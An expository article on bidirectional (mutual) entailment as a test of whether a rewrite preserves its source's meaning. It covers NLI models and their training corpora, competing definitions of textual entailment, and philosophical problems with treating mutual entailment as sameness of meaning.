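# Bidirectional entailment as a test of whether a rewrite keeps its source's meaning

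## The test and the ideas needed to follow it

Bidirectional entailment, or mutual entailment, holds between two texts when each entails the other, so that a typical reader of either text would have good grounds to infer the claims in the other. Computational linguists treat it as a working definition of paraphrase. Since about 2019 they have also used it as an automatic test of whether two texts, such as a passage and a machine's rewrite of it, have the same meaning. The test relies on natural-language-inference models (NLI models), which are classifiers that take two texts in order and label the relation between them as entailment, neutral or contradiction.

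Programs can rewrite text to make it plainer, more formal or closer to a given author's style, and the people who ask for this usually want the content to stay the same. Researchers call this task text style transfer. They usually score it on fluency, style accuracy and content preservation, according to *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025). Raters can judge fluency from the rewrite alone, but they must compare it with the source to judge content preservation. Counting shared words is a poor way to do this, because a thorough change of style replaces many of the source's words.

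Rewriting by large language models (LLMs) does change meaning in practice, though how often is less clear. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) examined LLM revisions of essays that people had written by 2021, before LLMs came into wide use. The revisions significantly altered the meaning even when the prompt supplied expert feedback and asked only for grammar edits. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), annotators checked LLM rewrites of individual claims and found changes of meaning uncommon. The prompts may explain part of the difference, since those for the claims included an added instruction to preserve the meaning. However, the annotators disagreed about which claims had changed. If careful readers can disagree about this, "keeps the meaning" needs a definition before anyone can automate the check.

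Human rating schemes give rough definitions of preserved meaning. Raters in *AuthorMix* (2026), a style-transfer study, chose between "fully preserved", "partially preserved" and "substantially changed". The rating guide in *RewriteLM* (2023) gives a rewrite full marks for content preservation if it omits nothing, and deducts marks for faithfulness if it adds significant factual statements. Because raters are slow and expensive, some projects use another program instead. In *Content vs. Form* (2026), a study of writing scores and socioeconomic background, an evaluator program receives the original essay and its restyled versions, with instructions to ignore style and answer yes or no for each on whether the content survived. A "no" triggers a second attempt at the rewrite. An evaluator prompted this way has no stated criterion for when two meanings are the same, and mutual entailment supplies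 one.

### Entailment in both directions

Entailment has a direction. In the account given by *Machine Translation Evaluation using Bi-directional Entailment* (2019), the entailed text carries a subset of the information in the entailing text. "The bridge opened on Monday" entails "the bridge has opened", and the reverse does not hold, since the second sentence leaves the day open. When entailment runs both ways, neither text carries information that the other lacks, and the two can still share very few words. The same paper offers the pair "Yoga is used to calm down body and mind" and "Yoga helps you relax, physically and mentally". (A strict reader might object that people can use yoga for a purpose it fails to serve.)

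Each direction of entailment detects a different fault in a rewrite. The forward direction tests whether the source entails the rewrite, and it fails when the rewrite claims something the source does not support. The backward direction tests whether the rewrite entails the source, and it fails when the rewrite has lost something the source claims. The forward direction covers roughly what *RewriteLM* scores as faithfulness, and the backward direction covers roughly what it scores as content preservation.

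All the examples use the same invented source: "The committee did not approve all twelve grants, and about half of the money was returned in March." Four rewrites follow, each with the directions of entailment that hold.

| Rewrite | Text | Forward: source entails rewrite | Backward: rewrite entails source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Not all twelve grants were approved; roughly half the money came back in March." | Holds | Holds |
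| B | "None of the twelve grants was approved; roughly half the money came back in March." | Fails | Holds |
| C | "Not all twelve grants were approved; roughly half the money came back." | Holds | Fails |
| D | "Not all twelve grants were approved; exactly half the money came back in March." | Fails | Holds |

Rewrite A is faithful. Rewrite B makes a stronger claim than the source. The backward direction holds, because a committee that approved none of the grants did not approve all of them. But the source would also be true if the committee had approved nine of twelve, so the forward direction fails. Rewrite D has the same pattern, because exactly half is a case of about half, but about half might be 47%. Rewrite C drops the month. Everything it claims follows from the source, but a reader could not infer "in March" from the rewrite.

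B and D fail even though each entails the whole source, because entailing the source only rules out omissions. A check of the backward direction alone would pass B, which misreports what the committee did, and a check of the forward direction alone would pass C.

The table depends on two assumptions. The first is that "did not approve all twelve" has its usual meaning, that at least one grant was not approved. The phrase can also mean, more rarely, that the committee turned down every grant, which would make B as faithful as A. The second is that the reader knows from context that this committee is the body that approves the grants, since none of the four rewrites names the committee.

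### What an NLI model takes in and gives out

An NLI model takes an ordered pair of texts, a premise followed by a hypothesis, and labels the hypothesis on the assumption that the premise is true. "Entailment" means that the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" means that it cannot be true if the premise is, and "neutral" covers everything else. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the labels with a photo caption, "Two dogs are running through a field." With that caption as the premise, "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction.

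Swapping the texts can change the label. With "There are animals outdoors" as the premise, the sentence about two running dogs becomes neutral, because the animals might be cows. The two-way test therefore runs the model forward, with the source as premise and the rewrite as hypothesis, and then backward, with the roles reversed. A program combines the two outputs into a verdict by one of several possible rules. For rewrite B, a model that made no mistakes would return neutral forward and entailment backward. Read literally, none of the four rewrites contradicts the source in either direction, so a program that checked only for contradictions would pass them all.

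NLI models learn to assign labels from sentence pairs that people have written and labelled. The two best-known collections are the Stanford corpus of Bowman and colleagues (SNLI), with 570,152 pairs, and MultiNLI, with 433,000. For SNLI, about 2,500 paid workers read photo captions without seeing the photos and wrote three new captions for each: one definitely true of the photo (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one definitely false (contradiction). *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MultiNLI, which extends the method from captions to ten genres, including government documents, telephone conversations, travel guides and fiction. During training, the model predicts a label for each pair, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make the human label more probable. Developers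 usually start with a language model already trained on a large body of ordinary text, so the labelled pairs mainly teach it to choose among the three labels.

What such a model classes as entailment depends on how its training labels were collected. Workers on both corpora were told to use the given sentence and what they knew about the world, so the labels reflect ordinary judgement and background knowledge, not formal proof. People sometimes disagree in these judgements. When four more workers labelled each pair in about a tenth of SNLI, at least three of the five labels matched for 98% of those pairs, and all five matched for 58%. Agreement was weakest on the neutral label, which is the correct one for every failed direction in the table above.

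The premises in these pairs also tend to be longer than the hypotheses. SNLI premises average 14.1 words and its hypotheses 8.3, and Williams and colleagues found the same tendency in MultiNLI. Bowman and colleagues observed that SNLI workers tended to keep hypotheses as short as they could while giving enough information for a clear judgement. Workers had to write something that followed from the premise, without having to make the premise follow from what they wrote. A rewrite is usually about as long as its source and repeats all or nearly all of its content, so the two-way test gives the model pairs unlike most of its training pairs.

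### How the idea developed

The link between paraphrase and entailment is older than the models. In *A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods*, Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis (2010) say the earliest computational treatment they know of is Culicover's work in 1968, which aimed to retrieve passages that answer a question put in ordinary language. Entailment between texts became a shared research task in 2005, with a competition under PASCAL, a European research network. In PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), the organisers Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini defined textual entailment as a directional relation in which a text entails a hypothesis if people would typically infer the hypothesis's meaning from the text. They chose this over strict entailment, the relation used in logic, in which the text cannot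 be true while the hypothesis is false. Seventeen groups submitted systems, which had to answer yes or no for each pair, as the third label was only introduced later.

Most of the applications the organisers had in mind need entailment in only one direction. A passage answers a question if it entails the answer, even if it also says much more. Machine translation was the exception. The organisers reasoned that a correct translation should mean the same as a human reference translation, so each should entail the other. However, their annotators judged each translation pair in only one direction, with the machine's version placed first in some pairs and second in others.

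Five years later, Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis described paraphrasing in general as textual entailment in both directions. They qualified this by saying that paraphrases convey "the same, or almost the same" information, because researchers in the field usually ignore fine distinctions. They also pointed out that some kinds of rewriting need entailment in only one direction. Most work on sentence compression lets a program drop less important details, so the original entails the shortened sentence, but the shortened sentence doesn't entail the original, as with rewrite C. A two-way test would reject such a compression even when it was exactly what the user wanted.

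At the time, the definition was hard to apply. Some systems translated sentences into logical formulas and looked for a proof, while many others compared surface strings or syntactic structures. The competition datasets held fewer than a thousand examples each, too few to train a neural network. SNLI, released in 2015, was large enough. The two-way test followed once models trained on SNLI and MultiNLI were good enough to use as components in other systems.

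Machine translation was again an early use, and the 2019 paper that supplied the yoga example proposed a metric that scores a translation by whether it and the reference entail each other. *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference* (Dušek and Kasner, 2020) applied the same idea to programs that turn database entries into prose. Dušek and Kasner used templates to convert the entries into simple sentences, then used an NLI model to test whether those sentences entailed the generated text and whether the text entailed them. If the data did not entail the text, the program had invented something, and if the text did not entail the data, the program had left something out. Of the early uses, this is the closest to checking a rewrite, because one text is taken as correct and the other has to match it.

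Nighojkar and Licato (2021) proposed mutual entailment as a general measure of equivalence in *Mutual Implication as a Measure of Textual Equivalence*, and recommended it as a complement to existing metrics. In a second paper that year, *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task*, they assumed that two sentences are paraphrases if and only if each entails the other. They told human paraphrasers to write a sentence from which a reader could infer the original "AND vice-versa", and checked the results with an NLI model. *Entailment Relation Aware Paraphrase Generation* (2022) notes that systems trained on collected examples follow a looser standard, approximate equivalence, and so lose control over which text entails which.

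The test has since become widely used outside rewriting. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) measures how uncertain a language model is of its answer to a question. The method draws several answers from the model, uses the test to group those that mean the same thing, adds up the probabilities within each group, and computes the entropy across the groups, which rises as probability spreads over more meanings. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if these count as three separate answers, but 0.33 if the first two are grouped.

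Two answers join the same group only if an NLI model trained on MultiNLI classifies each as entailing the other. Kuhn and colleagues attach the question to each answer before the comparison, because "Paris" on its own makes no claim that could entail anything. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) still evaluates this grouping method, among others. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) drops the NLI model and groups answers by the distance between their embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent them. Success at grouping answers is weak evidence about style rewriting, because telling "Paris" from "London" is a much coarser task than noticing that a paragraph has lost the words "in March".

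## What it means for one text to entail another

"Entailment" can mean strict entailment or textual entailment, and the choice changes the verdict on some rewrites. Suppose a rewriter turns the committee sentence from the previous section into rewrite E, "Some of the twelve grants were approved, but not all; roughly half the money came back in March." Most readers of the source would accept this, because they would expect an author to say so if the committee had turned down every grant. But the source would still be true if the committee had approved none, so it does not strictly entail rewrite E. In the backward direction, rewrite E entails the source in both senses. Rewrite E would therefore pass a two-way test based on textual entailment but fail one based on strict entailment.

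Researchers have put much more work into detecting entailment automatically than into defining it. *Defining Textual Entailment* (Korman, Mack and colleagues, 2018) tests a series of definitions against counterexamples, first relations from logic and then definitions based on what readers infer.

### Definitions taken from logic

Material implication, the "if ... then" of elementary logic, fails only when the text is true and the hypothesis is false. Korman and colleagues reject it as a definition of entailment, using the pair "Oswego is the capital of New York" and "El Paso is the capital of Texas". Both sentences are false, so under this definition the first would entail the second.

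Strict entailment excludes that pair, because Oswego could have been a capital without El Paso being one. However, a text that contradicts itself strictly entails everything, because it can never be true and so can never be true while a hypothesis is false. Every text also strictly entails any claim that cannot be false, such as the claim that El Paso either is or is not the Texan capital. Real documents can contradict themselves. In one of the paper's examples, a witness claims in a deposition to have been both at a friend's house and at the gym at 7:30 pm on the same day. If nobody can be in both places at once, the transcript strictly entails any rewrite.

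Relevant implication is strict entailment with the added condition that the derivation of the hypothesis must use everything in the text. This excludes hypotheses unrelated to the text but still allows ones that are very hard to derive. For example, a set of axioms relevantly implies a theorem even if proving it was a major intellectual achievement. A page that listed the axioms would not help someone who asked a search engine whether the theorem was true.

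A text doxastically implies a hypothesis when nobody could believe the text without also believing the hypothesis. "There are Algerians in Paris" should entail "There are Algerians in France", but a person who thinks Paris is in Italy could believe the first without believing the second. The definition is also too permissive. If nobody can believe "Something is green and nothing is green", then that sentence doxastically implies every other sentence. Combining doxastic with relevant implication does not fix the problem with the Algerians example. The same example counts against strict entailment, since Paris could one day belong to another country.

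### Definitions based on what readers infer

Under the most widely cited definition, a text entails a hypothesis if a person reading the text would typically infer that the hypothesis is most probably true. Korman and colleagues take this definition from *Recognizing textual entailment*, a 2009 article by Dagan, Dolan and colleagues. It correctly counts the Algerians case as entailment, because readers typically know where Paris is.

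Strict entailment does not cover some inferences that readers draw. "Most of the passengers in the crash last year survived" leads readers to infer "Some of the passengers died in the crash", although the first sentence would still be true if everyone had survived. Readers assume that the author would have written "all" if that were true. Linguists call such an inference an implicature, which the author conveys through the choice of wording without asserting it. The step from the committee sentence to rewrite E is also an implicature.

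Korman and colleagues still define entailment by what a reader would infer, but they change the wording. Someone who reads "Lions are dangerous" would infer that they are reading something right now, and someone who reads "All your base are belong to us" would infer that its author is not a native speaker of English. Neither conclusion comes from what the sentence asserts. Korman and colleagues therefore require the inference to run from the proposition the text expresses to the proposition the hypothesis expresses.

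Another problem is that "would infer" excludes entailments that readers are unlikely to notice. "Charles was enjoying a relaxing bath" entails that Charles does not have ablutophobia, an extreme fear of bathing, but hardly any reader would infer this. "Can infer" is too broad, because a confused person can infer "Tom is from Italy" from "Tom is from Paris". The organisers of the entailment competitions used both wordings, even for the same round. NIST's *RTE-5 Main Task Guidelines* (2009) has "would infer", while the overview of that round, *The Fifth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, has "can infer". Korman and colleagues settle on what a reader "would be justified in inferring", which includes the conclusion about Charles and excludes the one about Tom.

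Their next change removes the reference to probability. A reader of "John entered a million-ticket raffle" would be justified in thinking that John most probably lost. But the text leaves open who won, so a rewrite that said he lost would add a claim the source doesn't make. Demanding a higher probability would not help. With one ticket and one winner, John's chance of losing is 999,999 in a million, which is already more certain than most inferences people draw from ordinary prose. The reader must instead be justified in inferring that the hypothesis is true. The odds alone don't justify inferring that John lost, since somebody wins and nothing in the text suggests that it wasn't John. The resulting definition is that a text entails a hypothesis if, typically, a person reading the text would be justified in inferring the proposition expressed by the hypothesis from the proposition expressed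 by the text.

The passengers case fits the new definition less well than the 2009 one. The author wrote "most" when "all" was available, so a reader concludes that some passengers died. That conclusion rests on evidence from the wording, like the bad grammar in "All your base are belong to us", and the new definition excludes such evidence. The case could still count as entailment if the sentence expresses the proposition "most but not all", but then the definition depends on a disputed question about what sentences express. For the same reason, it is unclear how the definition applies to rewrite E.

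### Readers, chains of inference and cancellation

When entailment is defined in terms of readers, it depends on what those readers know. "Ferrous sulfate heptahydrate is green" entails "FeSO4·7H2O is green" for chemists, who know that both names refer to the same compound, but not for most other people. "Phil Rudd is from Tauranga" entails "Phil Rudd is from New Zealand" for readers who know where Tauranga is. Korman and colleagues therefore define entailment relative to a group of readers.

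They also argue that textual entailment is not transitive. A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds from A to B and from B to C, it holds from A to C. Strict entailment is transitive. As a counterexample for textual entailment, they imagine a theorem that takes at least 100 steps to prove from a set of axioms, with each step following trivially from the one before. A reader of any step would be justified in inferring the next, so each step textually entails the next. But a typical reader of the axioms would have no idea whether the theorem was true, so the axioms do not textually entail the theorem, as they would if textual entailment were transitive.

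The argument assumes that each step follows from the previous step alone. Real proofs often draw on several earlier lines, but a writer could satisfy the assumption by making every step repeat everything established so far. A more serious objection is that because a proof exists, there is a justification for inferring the theorem from the axioms. Korman and colleagues answer that a justification can exist without a given person having it. If every news channel has reported that Smith was found guilty, there is good reason to believe it, but someone who has not followed the news does not have that reason.

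This answer seems right, but it makes the result depend on how much unaided reasoning we assume a reader can do. In the bath example, a conclusion counts even if it would never occur to readers, provided they could easily reach it. The definition doesn't specify how many steps away a conclusion can be. An ideal reader who could see every consequence at once would be justified in inferring the theorem, so entailment would be transitive again and the objection to relevant implication would return. For readers with ordinary limits, the chain of inferences fails at some point, though no particular step marks where.

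Two entailments that each seem valid may also fail to combine into a third. "All of the passengers survived" seems to entail "Most of the passengers survived", which in turn seems to entail "Some of the passengers died". A logician would object that the two steps use different readings of "most", since the first holds only if "most" can include "all" and the second only if it cannot. But annotators and NLI models usually judge one pair of sentences at a time, so their judgments may rely on a different reading in each pair.

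Blanck, Noble and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Reverse-engineering NLI*, examined 2,975 two-step chains in which a model trained on SNLI and similar machine-written pairs had correctly labelled both steps as entailment. When they gave the model the first and last sentences of each chain, it returned entailment for 96.8%, neutral for 2.4% and contradiction for 0.8%. Failures were therefore rare in these chains of simple sentences about photographs, but even rare failures can matter when a program groups many texts by comparing pairs. The experiment did not include longer chains.

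Finally, further text can cancel a textual entailment, whereas adding premises never removes a strict consequence. A reader of "And the tree was happy" in the children's book *The Giving Tree* can infer that the tree was happy only until the next sentence, "But not really." In another of the paper's examples, "Bill is so responsible" stops entailing that Bill is responsible when it follows a report that he has once again forgotten to set his alarm. These examples depend on irony, and Korman and colleagues assume that the sarcastic sentence expresses a different proposition from the sincere one. One could therefore say that the added text changes the sentence's meaning rather than cancelling an entailment. The passenger example avoids this objection because "most" keeps its ordinary meaning throughout. "Most of the passengers survived; indeed, all of them did" gives no support to "some died".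 A program that compares a rewrite with one source sentence at a time can miss cancellations like these.

### The relation behind the training labels

The instructions for NLI corpora combine strict and everyday notions of entailment. SNLI's requirement that a caption be "definitely" true would exclude the inference that John lost the raffle, but its allowance for knowledge of the world permits the inference about the Algerians. The MultiNLI instructions described an entailed sentence as "necessarily true or appropriate whenever the premise is true", and "appropriate" is hard to define precisely.

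Blanck and colleagues give three ways to define the labels exactly. In the table, *a* is the premise and *b* is the hypothesis. "→" is material implication, "¬" means "not", "∧" means "and", "□" means "in every possible situation" and "◇" means "in at least one possible situation".

| Reading | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | a → b | a → ¬b | ¬(a → b) ∧ ¬(a → ¬b) |
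| Strict | □(a → b) | □(a → ¬b) | ◇(a ∧ b) ∧ ◇(a ∧ ¬b) |
| Possible premise | ◇a ∧ □(a → b) | ◇a ∧ □(a → ¬b) | Neither of the other two |

The material reading cannot be correct, because under it a pair would be neutral only if *b* were both true and false. The strict reading allows neutral pairs, but under it an impossible premise both entails and contradicts every hypothesis. The possible-premise reading prevents this, and it suits SNLI, where every premise is the caption of a real photograph. Since workers could use their knowledge of the world, Blanck and colleagues suggest counting only situations similar enough to the real one. Paris is in France in all of those situations, so the Algerians inference becomes valid and strict entailment comes much closer to textual entailment. The passengers inference stays invalid, because a crash that everyone survives is an ordinary possibility.

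Blanck and colleagues tested which reading their model had learned by reversing pairs that it had correctly labelled as contradictions. Under the strict reading, the reversed pair should also be a contradiction, and the model labelled it as one for 79.5% of 3,023 pairs. Under the possible-premise reading, the reversed pair only has to be something other than an entailment, and the model's label met that condition for 99.6% of pairs. They conclude that the possible-premise reading fits better, though they say they cannot yet separate the two completely.

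The evidence for that conclusion is thin. A prediction that excludes one of three labels is easier to satisfy than one that names the label. The two readings also disagree about reversal only when the hypothesis describes something impossible, and most false captions describe possible scenes, such as pets on a couch. The model's neutral labels may have another cause. In 25 of 50 reversed pairs that it labeled neutral, one sentence had a phrase like "the man" where the other had "a man", which leaves open whether they concern the same person. Bowman and colleagues had tied both sentences of each SNLI pair to a single scene to control this kind of ambiguity, but the model receives only the text.

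Neither modal reading covers implicature, and the corpora contain few entailments that go beyond the wording. In *Entailed Between the Lines*, Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues (2025) distinguish explicit entailments, which follow from word meanings and grammar, from implied ones, which need an extra step such as applying world knowledge or understanding conversational habits. They estimated that 9.33% of SNLI's entailments and 3.68% of MultiNLI's are implied, using a classifier whose outputs human annotators agreed with 92% of the time. They then trained one model on each corpus and tested both on a new dataset. The SNLI model recognised 94.3% of explicit entailments and 50.0% of implied ones, and the MultiNLI model recognised 96.5% and 52.8%.

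Some of the missed entailments may reflect reasonable caution. In one example, a colleague asks a woman if she wants to hang out later, and she replies that she could do with a stiff drink. The dataset treats her reply as implying that she hopes to spend time with the colleague, but a careful reader might withhold judgement. Still, the results suggest that NLI models reliably recognise restatements but are unpredictable on inferences that go further, such as rewrite E.

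The labels also record only what people accept. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, call this "entailment by democracy". They consider it reasonable for studying how people use language, but object that it gives no standard for deciding whether an inference is correct. If most annotators commit the same fallacy, a model can score well by reproducing it. The practice was partly deliberate, and they quote Christopher Manning's 2006 proposal that the judges should be careful, moderately informed people, but not semanticists. The word "justified" in Korman and colleagues' definition provides the missing standard in principle, but a majority vote can't establish that an inference is justified.

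Annotators also differ in how much they demand before they label a pair entailment. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, collected five new labels for each of 225 SNLI pairs originally labeled neutral. The new majority label was entailment for 31 of them. All five annotators agreed on 105 pairs and split three to two on 39. Their average confidence was 4.67 out of 6 on those 39 pairs and 5.39 on the unanimous ones, so many of those who disagreed were fairly sure of their answers. Riedler and colleagues chose the pairs to study how labels change when the photograph replaces the caption, so these proportions don't describe SNLI as a whole.

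Individual habits may explain some of the variation. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) includes a profile of an annotator who accepts entailment only for clear paraphrases, direct restatements and logical consequences. A language model wrote the profile, so it is weak evidence about the person, but an annotator with that standard would reject rewrite E. *Curing the SICK and Other NLI Maladies* (Kalouli, Hu and colleagues, 2023) proposes separate labels for logical and common-sense inference, which SNLI and MultiNLI do not distinguish.

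### Consequences for checking a rewrite

An NLI model trained on these labels applies roughly the standards of the crowd workers who supplied them, regardless of who the rewrite is for. This matters most when the rewrite is meant for people who know less than the source's readers. Korman and colleagues define entailment relative to the people who read the entailing text. When a specialist article is rewritten for the public, those people are specialists in the forward direction and the public in the backward direction. If the rewrite replaces "FeSO4·7H2O" with "ferrous sulfate heptahydrate", chemists can infer each version from the other, but most members of the public could not recover the formula from the name. The two-way test returns a single verdict and doesn't indicate which readers it holds for.

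The test can also pass a rewrite that turns a likely inference into a stated claim. The author of the committee sentence may have written "did not approve all twelve" because she did not know whether the committee had approved any. In Rewrite E, she asserts that it approved some. If the model labels this implicature as entailed, the forward direction passes. The backward direction does not catch the added claim because it detects only omissions.

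Repeated rewriting makes this worse. A second rewriter who works from rewrite E could reasonably change "some of the twelve grants were approved" to "the committee approved several grants". Because textual entailment is not transitive, each version can pass a check against the one before it while the last contains a claim the source never supported. A program that checks a series of rewrites should therefore compare every version with the source.

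## Whether mutual entailment is the same as sameness of meaning

Defining sameness of meaning as mutual entailment implies that mutual entailment is both sufficient and necessary for two texts to mean the same, and either claim could be false on its own. If mutual entailment isn't sufficient, a two-way test will accept some rewrites that changed the meaning, even if its NLI model makes no mistakes. If it isn't necessary, the test will reject some rewrites that kept the meaning.

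### The argument from inference

Nighojkar and Licato assume that two statements have the same meaning if and only if each entails the other. They draw on inferentialism, the view in philosophy of language that a statement's meaning lies in what follows from it and what it follows from. On this view, two statements with the same meaning have the same consequences, and they conclude that each must entail the other.

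Two texts with the same consequences entail each other, assuming only that every text entails itself. Suppose texts X and Y have the same consequences. X is a consequence of X, so it must also be a consequence of Y, which means that Y entails X. By the same reasoning, X entails Y.

A two-way test assumes that texts that entail each other have the same consequences. Suppose X and Y entail each other, and Y also entails Z. We can conclude from this that X entails Z only if entailment is transitive. Strict entailment is transitive, but textual entailment is not, because readers can follow each short step of an argument without seeing its conclusion.

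The 100-step proof from the previous section gives a case where the reverse step fails. Suppose there are 101 texts. The first states the axioms, and each later text repeats the one before it and adds the next line of the proof, so the last text contains the theorem. In each pair of neighbouring texts, the earlier entails the later because the added line follows trivially, and the later entails the earlier because it repeats it in full. But the last text entails the theorem and the first does not, so in at least one pair only the later text entails the theorem, which means that two texts can entail each other and still have different consequences.

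This gap probably matters little for ordinary prose, where few readers care about consequences that take dozens of steps to reach. A definition could also avoid the gap by comparing consequences directly. *Explainable Semantic Text Relations* defines equivalence between documents by comparing the questions that each one lets a reader answer. This definition doesn't need transitivity, but nobody can list every question a document answers, so a program has to work from a sample.

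### Necessary truths

Under strict entailment, texts that entail each other have the same consequences, but they can still seem to mean different things. Since every text strictly entails any claim that cannot be false, all necessary truths strictly entail one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) gives the examples "2+2 = 4" and "Equilateral triangles are equiangular". Both are true in every possible situation, but only the second is about triangles. A rewrite that replaced one theorem in a textbook with another would therefore pass a strict two-way test.

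The problem also affects sentences about everyday matters. "Mary is eating an ice cream" is logically equivalent to "Mary is eating an ice cream, and John is either eating chips or not." A rewriter could likewise add to Rewrite A, the faithful version of the committee sentence, that the treasurer either resigned or did not. The result and the source would still strictly entail each other, but readers would wonder why the treasurer was mentioned.

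The philosopher Rudolf Carnap dealt with this problem in *Meaning and Necessity* (1947). Working with formal languages, he described each way the world could be by a "state-description", a set that contains, for every atomic sentence of the language, either that sentence or its negation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, he gave two sentences the same intension if and only if they have the same truth value in every state-description. All logical truths therefore have the same intension. For synonymy Carnap required a stronger relation, intensional isomorphism, in which the parts of the two sentences fit together in the same way and each part has the same intension as its counterpart. The sentence about triangles has no part that matches "2", so it is not synonymous with "2+2 = 4".

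Intensional isomorphism is too strict a standard for rewriting. "Pat loves Chris" and "Chris is loved by Pat" fail it if we compare them part by part, because "loves" and "is loved by" stand for different relations. Rewrite A fails too, because nothing in it corresponds to "the committee". In *Structural Isomorphism of Meaning and Synonymy*, Duží similarly finds the units of the theory of structured meanings she works in "a bit too fine-grained". In other cases the standard is not strict enough. "Woodchuck" and "whistle-pig" name the same animal, so "All woodchucks are woodchucks" is isomorphic to "All woodchucks are whistle-pigs", but only the second could be informative.

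Some philosophers hold that sentences which are true in all the same situations express the same proposition. One argument for this starts from negation. If C and D are true in the same situations, then "not C" and "not D" are as well. Suppose there is only one proposition that is true exactly when C is false. Then "not C" and "not D" both express it, and negating it gives a single proposition that C and D both express. Anyone who thinks C and D can express different propositions has to reject this account of negation and give another.

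Timothy Williamson argues that when we sense a difference in meaning between sentences that entail each other, we are relying on unreliable rules of thumb. People accept "Vera is a vixen because Vera is a female fox" and reject "Vera is a female fox because Vera is a vixen", even though the two sentences differ only by swapping synonyms. If intuition is wrong about these sentences, it may also be wrong about theorems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several replies, including some that dispute his psychological evidence. The dispute matters little to someone checking a rewrite, because students still need the theorem about triangles that a rewrite removed from their textbook, even if philosophers decide that all theorems express one proposition.

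Textual entailment avoids the problem when a truth is hard to establish. Someone who reads "2+2 = 4" is not thereby justified in inferring Fermat's Last Theorem. But because textual entailment allows background knowledge, a similar problem arises for things that everyone knows. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis put the definition of paraphrase into symbols. If φ₁ and φ₂ are logical formulas for the two texts, B is the knowledge that all language users share, and ⊨ is logical entailment, then the texts are paraphrases if and only if

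(φ₁ ∧ B) ⊨ φ₂ and (φ₂ ∧ B) ⊨ φ₁.

Suppose B already contains the facts that Paris is in France and that snow is white. B then entails both facts on its own, so both conditions hold and "Paris is in France" counts as a paraphrase of "Snow is white". Neither fact is a necessary truth, so this problem arises in more cases than the one for strict entailment. The obvious fix is to require the text itself to contribute to the inference. Korman and colleagues' phrase "inferring from" may already imply this requirement, but the instructions used to create the NLI corpora do not state it.

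In an automatic test, the background knowledge B is whatever the NLI model has learned. Nighojkar and Licato report a pair of sentences about a federal magistrate. The main difference is that one has "Fort Lauderdale" and the other has "Fort Lauderdale, Florida". Their model did not find mutual entailment, apparently because it had not learned that the city is in Florida.

Knowledge of the world is also hard to separate from knowledge of what words mean. In an example from Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis, "Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa" entails "Mona Lisa is the work of Leonardo da Vinci" only if the background knowledge B includes the rule that whatever a person paints is that person's work. That rule could be part of the meaning of "paint" or a fact about painting.

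The philosopher W. V. Quine doubted that anyone could draw this line, or explain synonymy through necessity. Suppose we say that "bachelor" and "unmarried man" are synonyms because, necessarily, all and only bachelors are unmarried men. This works only if "necessarily" means something like "by virtue of meaning alone", which Quine thought we could not explain without relying on synonymy. Carnap's 1955 reply rejected the view that facts about translation settle only which things words apply to. A definition based on what readers infer avoids Quine's circle because it does not mention necessity, but its results depend on who the readers are.

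### Framing, tone and presupposition

"The glass is half full" and "The glass is half empty" entail each other for any reader, and neither is a necessary truth. The same is true of "You have a 40% chance of succeeding" and "You have a 60% chance of failing". But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, in discussing framing effects, that people are more inclined to expect success when they read the version about succeeding. A rewrite that changed the wording from success to failure in a leaflet about an operation would pass the entailment test in both directions, but it might lead some patients to refuse the operation.

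Two sentences can also pass the test while differing in tone. In *What Is a Paraphrase?*, Bhagat and Hovy (2013) compare "The school said that their buses seat 40 students each" with a version in which the buses "cram in" 40 students. They accept these as paraphrases, along with "slim" and "skinny", because they deliberately ignore differences in how the speaker evaluates the situation. Similarly, a rewriter who changes "the officials" to "the pen-pushers" refers to the same people but adds contempt. People disagree about whether the contempt is part of what the sentence claims, and a reader who thinks it is would say that the source does not entail the rewrite.

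Other pairs differ in emphasis. "Google bought YouTube" and "YouTube was sold to Google" describe one transaction from the two parties' points of view. A rewrite can also change what a text presupposes, or takes for granted. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis give the sentence "The drugs that slow down Alzheimer's disease work best the earlier you administer them", and they count it as entailing that drugs can slow the disease down. This sentence presupposes that such drugs exist, while "There are drugs that slow down Alzheimer's disease, and they work best the earlier you administer them" asserts it. Each version entails the other, but someone who replied "That's not true" to the first would normally be disputing the advice about timing, not the existence of the drugs.

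Bhagat and Hovy quote the linguist Eve Clark's view that "Every two forms (in language) contrast in meaning." If she is right, no rewrite keeps all of its source's meaning, and whoever orders the rewrite has to decide which differences matter. It helps to distinguish what a text tells readers about its subject from what it shows about the author's attitude. When an author changes her own "slim" to "skinny", most of the difference is in her attitude, so it is reasonable to call it style. The sentence about the buses, though, reports what the school said. A school is unlikely to say that it crams its pupils in, so the rewrite misrepresents the school's statement, which is a difference in content.

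Presupposition should usually count as content when the point is contested. A rewriter who turns "The minister lied, and he regrets it" into "The minister regrets lying" makes an accusation look like an established fact. Framing is harder to classify, since differently framed versions give the reader the same figures. It seems best to treat framing as content when readers are likely to act on the text, as patients do with a leaflet.

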